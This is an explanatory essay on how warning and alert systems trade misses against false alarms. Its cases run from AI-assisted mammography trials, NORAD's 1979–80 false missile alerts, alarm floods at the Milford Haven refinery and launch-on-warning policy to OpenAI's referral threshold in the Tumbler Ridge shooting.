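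The comparison of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, is less decisive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described as "fewer missed cancer cases". The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

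The share of cancers caught rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase. That share is the number found at screening divided by the total found at screening or in the interval afterwards, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers stay the same. Even with the control group's rate of interval cancers, the AI group would have reached about 78%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

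MASAI also tested two changes together, adding marks to the images and removing the second reader for low-scoring mammograms. The marks may have made each radiologist better, which would make up for the loss of a second reader, or the second reader may have added little to low-scoring mammograms. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show that an organization could safely drop second reviews without giving the remaining reviewer better tools.

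Other studies are less conclusive. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled three randomized or paired trials, including MASAI, and found that screening with AI detected 13% more cancers, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The accuracy of AI also varied so much between studies that they concluded a new program should first test it on its own patients. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes plans for a larger trial, which will test over three years, with nearly 700,000 women, whether one specialist with AI can do most of the work that now takes two.

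### Second reviews when time is short

There is usually time for a second person to read a mammogram, but many alerts are too urgent to hold for a second review. If two people review an alert one after the other, the second review adds to the relay delay. If they review it at the same time and must agree, the alert is still held until the slower reviewer finishes.

Suppose each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of finishing before the deadline, and the system drops any alert without enough approvals by then. Each reviewer then passes on 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of real alerts in time. If two reviewers must both agree, 52% of real alerts get through, so the rule loses almost half of them, compared with about a fifth when there is plenty of time. If two of three must agree, 81% get through, and if either of two suffices, 92% do.

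The outcome also depends on what the system does when a reviewer hasn't answered. If it treats silence as approval, the agreement rule passes on 85% of real alerts but also 6% of false ones, which is slightly worse than one reviewer with enough time. Treating silence as approval would be unacceptable for a catastrophic and irreversible response, such as a missile launch, but may be the better choice for a minor one, such as pausing a computer process for an hour. An organization can also combine the rules, letting any one reviewer take a reversible step at once and requiring agreement for anything more.

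MASAI's selective use of a second reader could work in much faster systems, because a program can score each alert in moments and send most alerts to only one person. This would be especially useful where alerts wait in a queue. But the score has to be good at identifying the cases where a second opinion matters. Developers can train and test radiology programs on thousands of confirmed cancers, and the trial followed women for two years to find cancers that screening had missed. Nobody has a comparable record of real missile attacks, and an unfamiliar attack might get a low score and therefore only one reviewer. MASAI also provides no evidence about how well people review under time pressure.

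### Estimating misses from a sample of dismissed alerts

Whatever rule an organization uses, it needs to know how many real dangers its reviewers dismiss. It can estimate this number by re-examining a random sample of dismissed alerts and scaling up the result, since re-examining all of them would double the work.

Suppose reviewers pass on 900 real alerts in a year and dismiss 100,000 alerts, 100 of which were also real. Their true miss rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, but nobody knows about the 100. An auditor draws n dismissed alerts at random, investigates each one thoroughly and finds that k were real. The estimates are

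missed dangers = 100,000 × k / n

miss rate = missed dangers / (missed dangers + 900)

If the auditor checks 10,000 dismissals and finds 10 real dangers, the formulas give 100 missed dangers and a miss rate of 10%.

A small sample will often contain no missed dangers. If a share q of dismissed alerts is real, the probability of finding none in a sample of n is about (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when q is about 3/n, so if an auditor finds none, the share could still plausibly be that high.

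| Dismissed alerts checked | Missed dangers found, on average | Chance of finding none | Highest plausible miss rate if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 25% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 3% |

An auditor who checks 100 dismissals and finds them all correct has learned almost nothing about the miss rate. More than a third of the time, even 1,000 checks will find no missed dangers. Estimating how many dangers were missed takes more work than detecting that there are some. For an estimate within 50% either way, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs to check about 13,000 dismissals. An estimate within 20% requires about 49,000 checks, nearly half of all dismissals. If only one dismissed alert in a million is real, the auditor must check about 3 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

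Auditors can estimate the number of missed dangers more precisely by checking a larger share of the most suspicious dismissals. Suppose the 10,000 dismissed alerts with the highest scores contain 80 of the 100 missed dangers. The auditor checks 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 90,000. Each danger found in the high-scoring group then counts as 2, and each one in the low-scoring group counts as 18, because each checked alert represents that many alerts. For the same 10,000 checks, the margin of error is about a third smaller than with a simple random sample.

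The auditor cannot skip the low-scoring group, because a search guided by one program will miss whatever that program misses. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a French study that used AI to re-read mammograms previously classed as normal or benign. Such a search can find missed cancers, but it gives only a minimum count.

Ciurescu and colleagues faced the same limit when they checked their own literature search. They screened 1,743 records with one set of rules, then screened them all again with a second, separately written set. They examined the 250 records for which the two sets gave different results and found that the original rules had wrongly rejected six eligible studies, three of which they had already recovered from reference lists. This was a serious error rate for a review that included only 26 studies. But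 they did not examine the records that both sets had rejected, so the comparison could not reveal a study that both had missed.

The re-examination also has to be very accurate. If the auditor wrongly calls just 0.5% of harmless alerts real, a sample of 1,000 produces about 5 false discoveries for each true one, and the estimate is about 600 missed dangers instead of 100. If the auditor relies on the same information and habits as the original reviewers, the estimate will be too low. An auditor who recognizes only half of the missed dangers would put the miss rate at about 5% instead of 10%. The best check is therefore evidence that the reviewers did not have, especially evidence of what happened afterwards, such as a cancer diagnosis after a clear mammogram.

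## How warning systems have been redesigned

Reviewers who share information can make the same mistakes, so engineers and managers have also changed the warning systems. They have added independent evidence, cut the number of alerts, decided in advance who or what should act, and looked for ways to give people more time to decide. Many of these changes followed an accident or a false alarm, and much of the evidence for them only compares results before and after the change.

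### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live displays. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the military launched ten fighters and sent up the president's airborne command post without the president. NORAD's investigators spent four months on the failure but could not reproduce it. Their commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

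On June 3, 1980, a different fault arose in the equipment that sent NORAD's conclusions to the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (US Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that a faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

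Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not fit the pattern of a plausible attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. But NORAD's officers could not see the false messages, because they had no display of what their computers were sending out.

Programmers then changed the software to recognize the error if it happened again. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the error recurred on June 6 while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault. The new software did not identify it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

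To prevent a repeat of the 1979 failure, NORAD moved its software testing to a separate copy of the system, which cost $16 million. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that this type of false alert should not recur. In response to the 1980 failures, NORAD replaced the blank attack warnings with ordinary test messages, added an automatic check that each outgoing message matched the data behind it, and gave its officers a display of what they were sending. Its commander in chief now also had to release every outgoing warning, which gave someone a chance to stop a false message but added a step to relaying a true one.

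The military also changed what recipients of warnings had to do. Before June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors. According to a declassified command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly ordered commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat.

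### Escalation in stages

Officers assessed missile warnings in a series of conference calls, each with more senior participants than the last. A missile display conference connected the duty officers at the command posts. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, joined a threat assessment conference and could order steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would bring in the president.

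Hart and Goldwater counted 3,850 missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, of which 147 dealt with possible threats to North America. Four threat assessment conferences took place in the same period, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. This staged process therefore kept thousands of false or harmless alerts from reaching the president, though each one required a short call.

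Convening a conference can also trigger a response. On June 3, the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference after every command post had decided the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference procedure included preparing an airborne command post in the Pacific for takeoff. The aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

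*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives NORAD's counts for the years before and after the changes.

| Year | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

The drop after 1980 is unlikely to be due to chance. If threat assessment conferences had continued at random, averaging two a year, the probability of three years without any would have been about 0.25%. But this is only a before-and-after comparison, and NORAD had changed the criteria for calling a conference. According to Marsh, the commander would probably stop the process under the new procedure if the sensor site did not confirm a launch. The counts therefore show that officers escalated fewer alerts, but they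 don't show whether the equipment produced fewer false alerts.

The equipment still had faults. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported that, despite NORAD's work, the false events "have not stopped". Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, wrote that failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. These accounts and the counts suggest that the filter improved more than the detectors did. Nobody could measure whether the stricter filter would also have delayed the response to a real attack.

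### Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree

Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars detect the missile itself, so a harmless event that causes a false alarm in one may not cause one in the other. On October 3, 1979, for example, a radar in Oregon reported part of an old rocket falling out of orbit as a missile launched from a submarine. An infrared satellite would not have detected a launch, because the rocket's engine was no longer burning.

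In the earlier million-case example, one detector with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produced about 10 real alerts and 1,000 false ones. If an alert counts only when a second, equally good and independent detector agrees, the combined hit rate falls to 98% and the combined false-alarm rate falls to 1 in 1,000,000, by the same formula as for two reviewers.

The pair would produce about 9.8 real alerts and one false one. The share of alerts that are real rises from 1% to 91%, but misses also increase slightly.

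As with reviewers, the benefit shrinks quickly if errors are correlated. If 1% of each detector's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the other, the pair produces about 11 false alerts, and 47% of its alerts are real. The failures of 1979 and 1980 had this kind of shared cause. Test data or a bad chip in a shared computer can produce what look like detections from several sensors at once. Officers could expose those errors only because they also had data that bypassed the shared equipment.

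PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four false alarms. In three of them, officers decided not to respond after satellites showed no sign of a launch. In the fourth, in the Soviet Union in 1983, the satellites caused the alarm, so officers needed another source to check them against. These cases show how a second source can help, but not how often it would confirm a real attack.

Waiting for the second sensor shortens the president's decision time. In Marsh's model, a radar confirms a launch 3 to 7 minutes after the satellites detect it. For a land-based missile, waiting for the slowest confirmation would leave the president 17.5 minutes to decide instead of 20.5. For a submarine-launched missile that takes 12 minutes to arrive, the president would have 2.5 minutes at best and none at worst. Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, received a call about the false radar alert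 in 1979. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

The rule also creates a new way to miss an attack. If one kind of sensor were out of service, or an enemy had destroyed or blinded it, a strict rule would block any confirmation. Senators Hart and Goldwater raised a related worry about the officers, who had correctly recognized the stray data in June. The senators asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack if similar errors had come just before it.

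### Fewer alarms at a refinery

Independent evidence doesn't help operators much if they have no time to look at it. On July 24, 1994, an explosion at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Operators had tried to open a valve that let liquid out of part of the plant. Their control system showed the valve as open, but it was shut. According to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*, they eventually tried to send the excess liquid to a flare, which burns off unwanted material. The flare system was overloaded, and a corroded pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapor. Rebuilding the refinery cost about £48 million.

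In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the official investigation. Most were consequences of the same disturbance. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also says the control screens did not give them the overview of the process they needed, and that they tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

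IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, lists several recommendations from the accident. Plants should limit alarms to a number the operator can effectively monitor, and should document the required response to each one. They should also review plant modifications for hazards, including emergency modifications.

EEMUA 191, guidance first published in 1999 by an association of companies that use industrial equipment, later set benchmarks for how many alarms an operator can handle. Under these benchmarks, an average of one alarm every 10 minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. The guidance classes up to 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes of a plant upset as manageable. Alarms in the final minutes at Milford Haven came at about 25 times that rate.

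ISA-18.2, an American standard first issued in 2009, uses similar rates and says an alarm must require a timely response from the operator. Engineers who apply it ask of each alarm in a plant what the operator should do and what happens if nobody does it. If there is nothing to do, the signal should be a record or message instead. The standard also suggests giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority, so the ranking helps operators choose among them.

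Following either document does not guarantee that operators will have enough time. If alarms arrive every 10 minutes on average and an operator takes 10 minutes to resolve each one, then under the earlier model, the queue would keep growing. If each alarm takes 5 minutes, the same model gives an average of 10 minutes from the alarm to its resolution. A plant therefore has to consider how long each alarm takes to resolve as well as how many there are.

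Alarm rates are also an incomplete measure of safety. Engineers can meet a target rate by deleting useful alarms as well as useless ones, and a lower count does not show whether operators catch more faults. At Milford Haven, fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but their screen would still have shown a closed valve as open. They also needed evidence that did not depend on the valve's signal, such as a comparison of how much liquid was entering and leaving.

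### Fewer alarms on a hospital ward

*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) reports the results of a similar change that Boston Medical Center tested on a heart-monitoring ward. The monitors had been sounding many low-level warnings that stopped on their own when a patient's heart rate returned to the set range, so nurses had learned that they could often ignore them.

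The hospital widened the heart-rate limits and removed many of these warnings. It turned others into high-priority alarms that kept sounding until a nurse responded. An audible alarm was therefore more likely to mean that a patient needed attention. Audible alarms on the ward fell 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967. Whalen and colleagues reported no harm to patients from missed heart problems.

Staff may miss fewer emergencies after such a change, even if it removes a few real alerts, because they respond better to the rest. For example, if staff used to respond in time to 90% of real alerts and the change removes 2% of those alerts, staff will respond in time to more emergencies than before if they do so for at least 92% of the remaining real alerts.

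The Boston result is a before-and-after comparison on one ward, with no similar ward as a control. The reduction in alarms is far too large to be due to chance, but the evidence on patient harm is weaker because serious emergencies are uncommon. For example, if 20 patients had an emergency during a trial and staff missed none of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. To measure the effect on patients, hospitals would need to introduce the change on many wards in a random order and record missed emergencies as well as alarms.

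### The Überlingen collision and the rule that followed

On July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller noticed late that the two were on a collision course and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their collision-avoidance device told them to climb, while the cargo plane's device told its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the device, so both aircraft descended.

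Each alert system had detected the danger. The devices had also exchanged signals so that they would give opposite instructions, but this protects the aircraft only if neither crew does the reverse of what its device instructs. The controller couldn't see the devices' instructions, and the Russian crew had only seconds to decide which order to trust.

German investigators found that the international rules for using the device were incomplete and partly contradictory. The danger was already known, because conflicting instructions from a controller and the device had nearly caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, revised its procedures to require pilots to follow the device even when a controller tells them otherwise. Once a pilot reports an instruction from the device, the controller must stop trying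 to change that aircraft's path.

The rule reduces late and contradictory responses, and it takes no time during the emergency. Its effect on collisions is uncertain because collisions between airliners were already so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence, and other equipment and training changed as well. The case for the rule rests mainly on the reasoning that two coordinated instructions separate the aircraft, but a third instruction from someone who cannot see the other two may undo them.

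Pilots who always obey the device also depend on it being right and on it working in their situation. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, killing 67 people. At that height, the device can warn pilots of traffic but does not tell them to climb or descend, because those instructions could be dangerous so close to the ground.

### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

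Fighter pilots can black out in tight turns, and an unconscious pilot cannot follow even a clear rule. Others have flown into the ground while disoriented or concentrating on a target. A louder alarm would not have saved many of these pilots. In 2014, the US Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with a system that automatically flies the aircraft away from the ground.

The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point at which it can recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. A conscious pilot can override the system.

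The system keeps false alarms low by waiting until nearly the last moment to act. By then, most pilots who intend to pull up have already done so, and the remaining cases are much more likely to be real emergencies. Suppose a diving aircraft loses 500 feet a second and needs 2,000 feet to recover. A system that acted 2 seconds before it had to would take over at 3,000 feet, where many pilots on low-level flights would still be fully in control. This fits the designers' priorities, which were, in order, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with normal flying, and to prevent a collision.

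The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. Each save rests on a judgment that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when a recording shows an unconscious pilot heading for the ground, and harder when the pilot was already starting to pull up. The count also leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. It is still more direct evidence than a change in the overall crash rate, because investigators can reconstruct individual flights.

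Automatic control can cause harm when its data are wrong. The 737 MAX software described earlier could act on a single bad sensor, and it pushed the aircraft toward the ground. The F-16 system pulls away from the ground and then returns control to the pilot, so a mistaken activation will usually do much less harm. An error in the aircraft's position or the terrain map could still make the system act too late or not at all.

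### Ending the option to launch on warning

Launching on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any enemy warhead explodes. Marsh uses the term only for a launch based on one kind of sensor, and says "launch under attack" when two kinds agree. Critics who want to end the option usually use the term for both. They would remove the deadline by waiting until an attack had certainly happened, rather than add a check within the available minutes.

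Marsh calculated how much the choice between one kind of sensor and two would matter. By her count, NORAD had six false alarms in six years that were serious enough for a threat assessment conference. In the worst case, where a president launches whenever such an alarm lasts long enough, a mistaken war could be expected after about a year.

If a launch required two kinds of sensor to agree, two false alarms would have to overlap. Marsh assumed that a false missile attack lasts 30 minutes, and that the alarms must overlap for at least 3 minutes to allow time for a launch. The second alarm must therefore start within 27 minutes of the first. With random, independent alarms averaging one a year, the probability of this is

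27 / (365 × 24 × 60) = 0.000051

The expected wait for an accidental war is then 1 / 0.000051, or about 19,500 years. Marsh concluded that launching on one kind of sensor was too dangerous and that requiring two was much safer.

The longer estimate, about 19,500 years, depends almost entirely on Marsh's assumption that the two kinds of sensor produce false alarms independently. If one false alarm in 1,000 had a cause that affected both, the expected wait would fall to about 950 years. The assumption is especially doubtful because test data had entered NORAD's shared computer only six years earlier. On the other hand, her calculation assumes that a president would launch every time, and officers have several other reasons to doubt a false attack. Neither number is a reliable forecast, but comparing them shows that rare shared failures matter more than ordinary false alarms.

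Critics want to end the option because they argue that no check completed within a few minutes can rule out such a failure. The National Security Archive describes Blair's view that the option, once it became part of war planning in the late 1970s, weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was under way or had already happened. Some critics also want to take the land-based Minuteman missiles off high alert so that nobody could launch them within minutes.

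Defenders of the option to launch on warning argue that an enemy knows where the missile silos are, so an attack could destroy many of the missiles if the president waits. Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in a war, so a president who waits may have fewer ways to give orders. Defenders add that the option discourages an attack on the silos, because an enemy can't be sure the missiles will still be there. Taking missiles off alert could also start a race to put them back on alert during a crisis, when each side would fear being second.

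According to an opinion article in Warrior Maven, critics exaggerate the danger from the 1979 and 1980 false alarms. The article cites Bob Bell, a former White House official, who said in 1999 that the United States had never had a strategy of launching on warning. Hart and Goldwater also concluded that the 1980 errors had not brought the country close to nuclear war. But even if the United States does not plan to rely on launching on warning, a president who has that option must still decide within minutes whether to use it.

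The only benefit of launching on warning is being able to use the silo missiles in the retaliation, while a mistaken launch starts a nuclear war. Suppose starting a war by mistake is 100 times as bad as losing the silo missiles in a real attack. Under the threshold rule given earlier, the president should then launch only if the odds of a real attack exceed 100 to 1 (a probability of just over 99%). Submarines that can survive an attack and retaliate make losing the silo missiles matter less, so the president would need to be even more certain.

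The calculation treats the chance of an attack as fixed, whereas defenders of the option say it lowers that chance. Their argument would be strong if the silo missiles were the main deterrent, but it is weaker for a country with submarines at sea, because an enemy who destroyed every silo would still face retaliation. Ending the option therefore seems better for the United States as long as its submarines, and the means of sending them orders, would survive an attack. Improving those communications would give a president more time to decide than shortening the warning process by a minute.

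The United States has kept the option of launching its missiles during an attack, but the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said the country did not rely on it to make retaliation credible. In 2025, the Air Force still had about 400 Minuteman missiles deployed in silos. The Pentagon has reported since 2020 that China is moving toward the ability to launch on warning, which would put Chinese leaders under the same time pressure.

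### Which errors each change reduces, and what it costs in time

The changes differ in the error they are meant to reduce, and several of them use time that others save.

| Change | Error it mainly reduces | Effect on time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate testing from live systems | False alarms | None during an alert | The cause of one failure; no measured rate |
| Require two kinds of sensor | False responses | Adds 3 to 7 minutes in Marsh's model | Before-and-after counts, with changed criteria |
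| Escalate in stages | False responses | Adds a call at each stage | Records of how many alerts reached each stage |
| Reduce and rank alarms | Misses by overloaded staff | Frees time for the remaining alarms | Before-and-after counts on one hospital ward |
| Make pilots follow the device | Contradictory or late responses | Saves seconds | Accident investigations and the logic of coordination |
| Recover aircraft automatically | Failures to respond | Removes the human delay | Reconstructions of individual flights |
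| Wait for a nuclear explosion before launching | Mistaken launches | Removes the deadline set by the missiles' arrival | Models and argument only |

Some combinations of changes work better than any single change. A refinery that removes useless alarms gives its operators time to check a doubtful valve reading against another instrument. A missile warning center can alert bomber crews on a warning from one source, because the crews can shut their engines down again, but require two sources before anyone considers a launch. Even a reversible step carries risk, because the other side may see bombers preparing for takeoff and respond in kind.

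Automatic action suits emergencies in which people cannot respond in time and a mistaken response does little harm. An unnecessary automatic pull-up, for example, usually causes a fighter pilot only a few seconds of discomfort. A mistaken missile launch would do immense harm, so speeding up or automating the launch decision would be the wrong way to deal with a shortage of time.

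## Alerts about dangerous users at AI developers

People sometimes describe violent plans or fantasies to a chatbot, so an AI developer may learn of a danger before anyone else. The developer's most serious response is to report the user to the police, which is called a referral. Its staff have to decide from text alone whether a stranger is planning an attack, writing a story or venting anger.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described its process for handling alerts about dangerous users in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Programs scan conversations and flag some of them. A trained reviewer reads each flagged conversation in context, then dismisses it, acts against the account or escalates the case. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria, and notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Every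 stage can stop an alert, as in the missile warning chain.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account without telling the police.

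OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the outline of these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her. The company banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

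The Wall Street Journal revealed that OpenAI employees had debated whether to alert the police about a user's messages. According to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, the user described gun violence over several days and about a dozen employees discussed her messages. Some urged senior managers to contact the police, but the company decided against it. Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had considered alerting the police.

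One of the victims' lawsuits, filed in April on behalf of a badly injured 12-year-old girl, alleges that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities, but OpenAI's leaders chose only to deactivate the account (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more complaints followed in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that these complaints newly allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the safety team. One alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. The plaintiff makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning she believes it but doesn't claim to know it firsthand.

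Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and said political and public relations factors played no part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the remarks Bond quotes, he does not say who made the decision or whether the investigators recommended a referral.

### Threshold, reviewers or final decision

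The detector flagged the account, and the reviewers judged the messages serious enough for a ban. The first failure therefore came in deciding whether to refer the case, because either the threshold was too high or someone applied it badly.

O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI has since changed its criteria and would refer the same account if it discovered it today, which suggests that the old threshold was the problem. But she was writing 16 days after the shooting, and the messages must look more alarming to anyone who knows what followed. A fairer test would be to mix them with messages from harmless users and give them to reviewers who don't know the outcome, with some using the old criteria and others the new ones.

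If the lawsuits are right, the people who had studied the messages most closely wanted a referral and someone above them refused. Looser written criteria would not reliably prevent such a refusal. Both explanations could be partly true, since employees may have been alarmed while their managers correctly applied a rule that required evidence of an imminent attack. The confirmed facts are better explained by a threshold that was too high than by careless reviewing, but outsiders can't settle the question without the messages. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported in February that OpenAI had not given the messages to the Canadian government or the public.

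People at OpenAI had enough time to consult an outside expert or ask for a second investigation, though they could not have known how long they had. Almost eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, whereas Petrov had minutes to judge a missile warning.

Requiring violence to be imminent made poor use of that time. An attack planned for the following winter is not imminent in June, so a strict test rejects it just when the police have the most time to investigate. Imminence is a poor measure of how dangerous someone is, though it is a sensible condition for breaking down a door or disclosing private messages without any further check.

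The ban kept reviewers from seeing anything more on the shooter's first account, but she could still use ChatGPT by opening another. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return did not detect the second account. According to O'Leary, OpenAI found it only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. If the company had linked the two accounts earlier, her return after a ban for violence would have been further evidence for a referral.

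A referral might not have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to take it seriously, find her and have legal grounds to act. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, believes the attack could have been prevented, but the public evidence doesn't show what officers would have found in June 2025 or what they could have done.

### What OpenAI changed

Under the new criteria, a user does not have to mention a target, a means and a time for reviewers to find a risk of imminent violence. People planning an attack have little reason to tell a chatbot all three. Outside specialists, including some from law enforcement, helped OpenAI revise the criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts now help it assess difficult cases.

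The change mainly affects how much evidence reviewers need. In April, OpenAI still described its test as "imminent and credible" risk, so someone who seems likely to attack in a year might not meet that test.

OpenAI also agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use. Direct contacts reduce the delay after the company decides to refer a case to police, but they would have made no difference in June 2025, when it decided against a referral.

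O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised the criteria "several months ago", which puts the change before the shooting. The company did not answer questions about the exact date, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. Between that change and February 10, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, but O'Leary's letter does not mention any such review. Unlike a missile warning, which is useless after an hour, a report about a dangerous person may still be useful months later, so a developer that lowers its threshold should look again at the cases it recently declined to refer.

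In October, OpenAI announced some milder responses. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and the company may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending a chat does a harmless user much less damage than a police visit, so it makes sense to do it on weaker evidence, but it doesn't warn anyone who might be in danger.

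### What a count of 200 referrals leaves out

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company did not break the total down by outcome or place, or give a figure for an earlier quarter. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not say how many users or conversations were behind the referrals.

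A developer can report the same number of referrals whether it catches most dangerous users or very few. For example, two developers that each have 100 dangerous users in a quarter could both announce 200 referrals, even if one referred 80 dangerous users and 120 harmless people and the other referred 4 dangerous users and 196 harmless people.

To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how many alerts the developer reviewed, how many it dismissed and what happened after each referral. They would also need someone to re-examine a random sample of the dismissals, as in the audit described earlier.

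Even good records of outcomes would leave some doubt about whether an alert prevented an attack, because someone who does nothing violent after a police visit may never have intended any harm. A developer could still report how often the police opened an investigation, found weapons or closed the matter after a brief check.

OpenAI linked to two news reports as examples of useful referrals. One, as Rijo describes it, concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so the police must have arrested him around June 20. The referral therefore came before the third quarter and can't be one of the 200.

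The farmer's lawyer says his client is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversation. If so, the police had less context than OpenAI's reviewers. For example, an exchange that began as fiction might look like a confession. The other example was a cyberstalking case in Florida.

OpenAI publishes more about other kinds of contact with the authorities. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for users' content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The authorities make these requests, whereas the company initiates referrals. The page also lists 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse, but it has no figure for violence referrals. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and an update every six months. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing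 any particular measure, such as referrals by country. Comparing developers would require the same measures from each.

Outsiders can sometimes test an alert system. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, linked a dozen teen test accounts to parent accounts and wrote to ChatGPT from each for up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, ChatGPT sent the parents no alerts, although OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour. OpenAI replied that alerts may not work for a few hours after someone links the accounts, and that a technical fault may have caused a delay.

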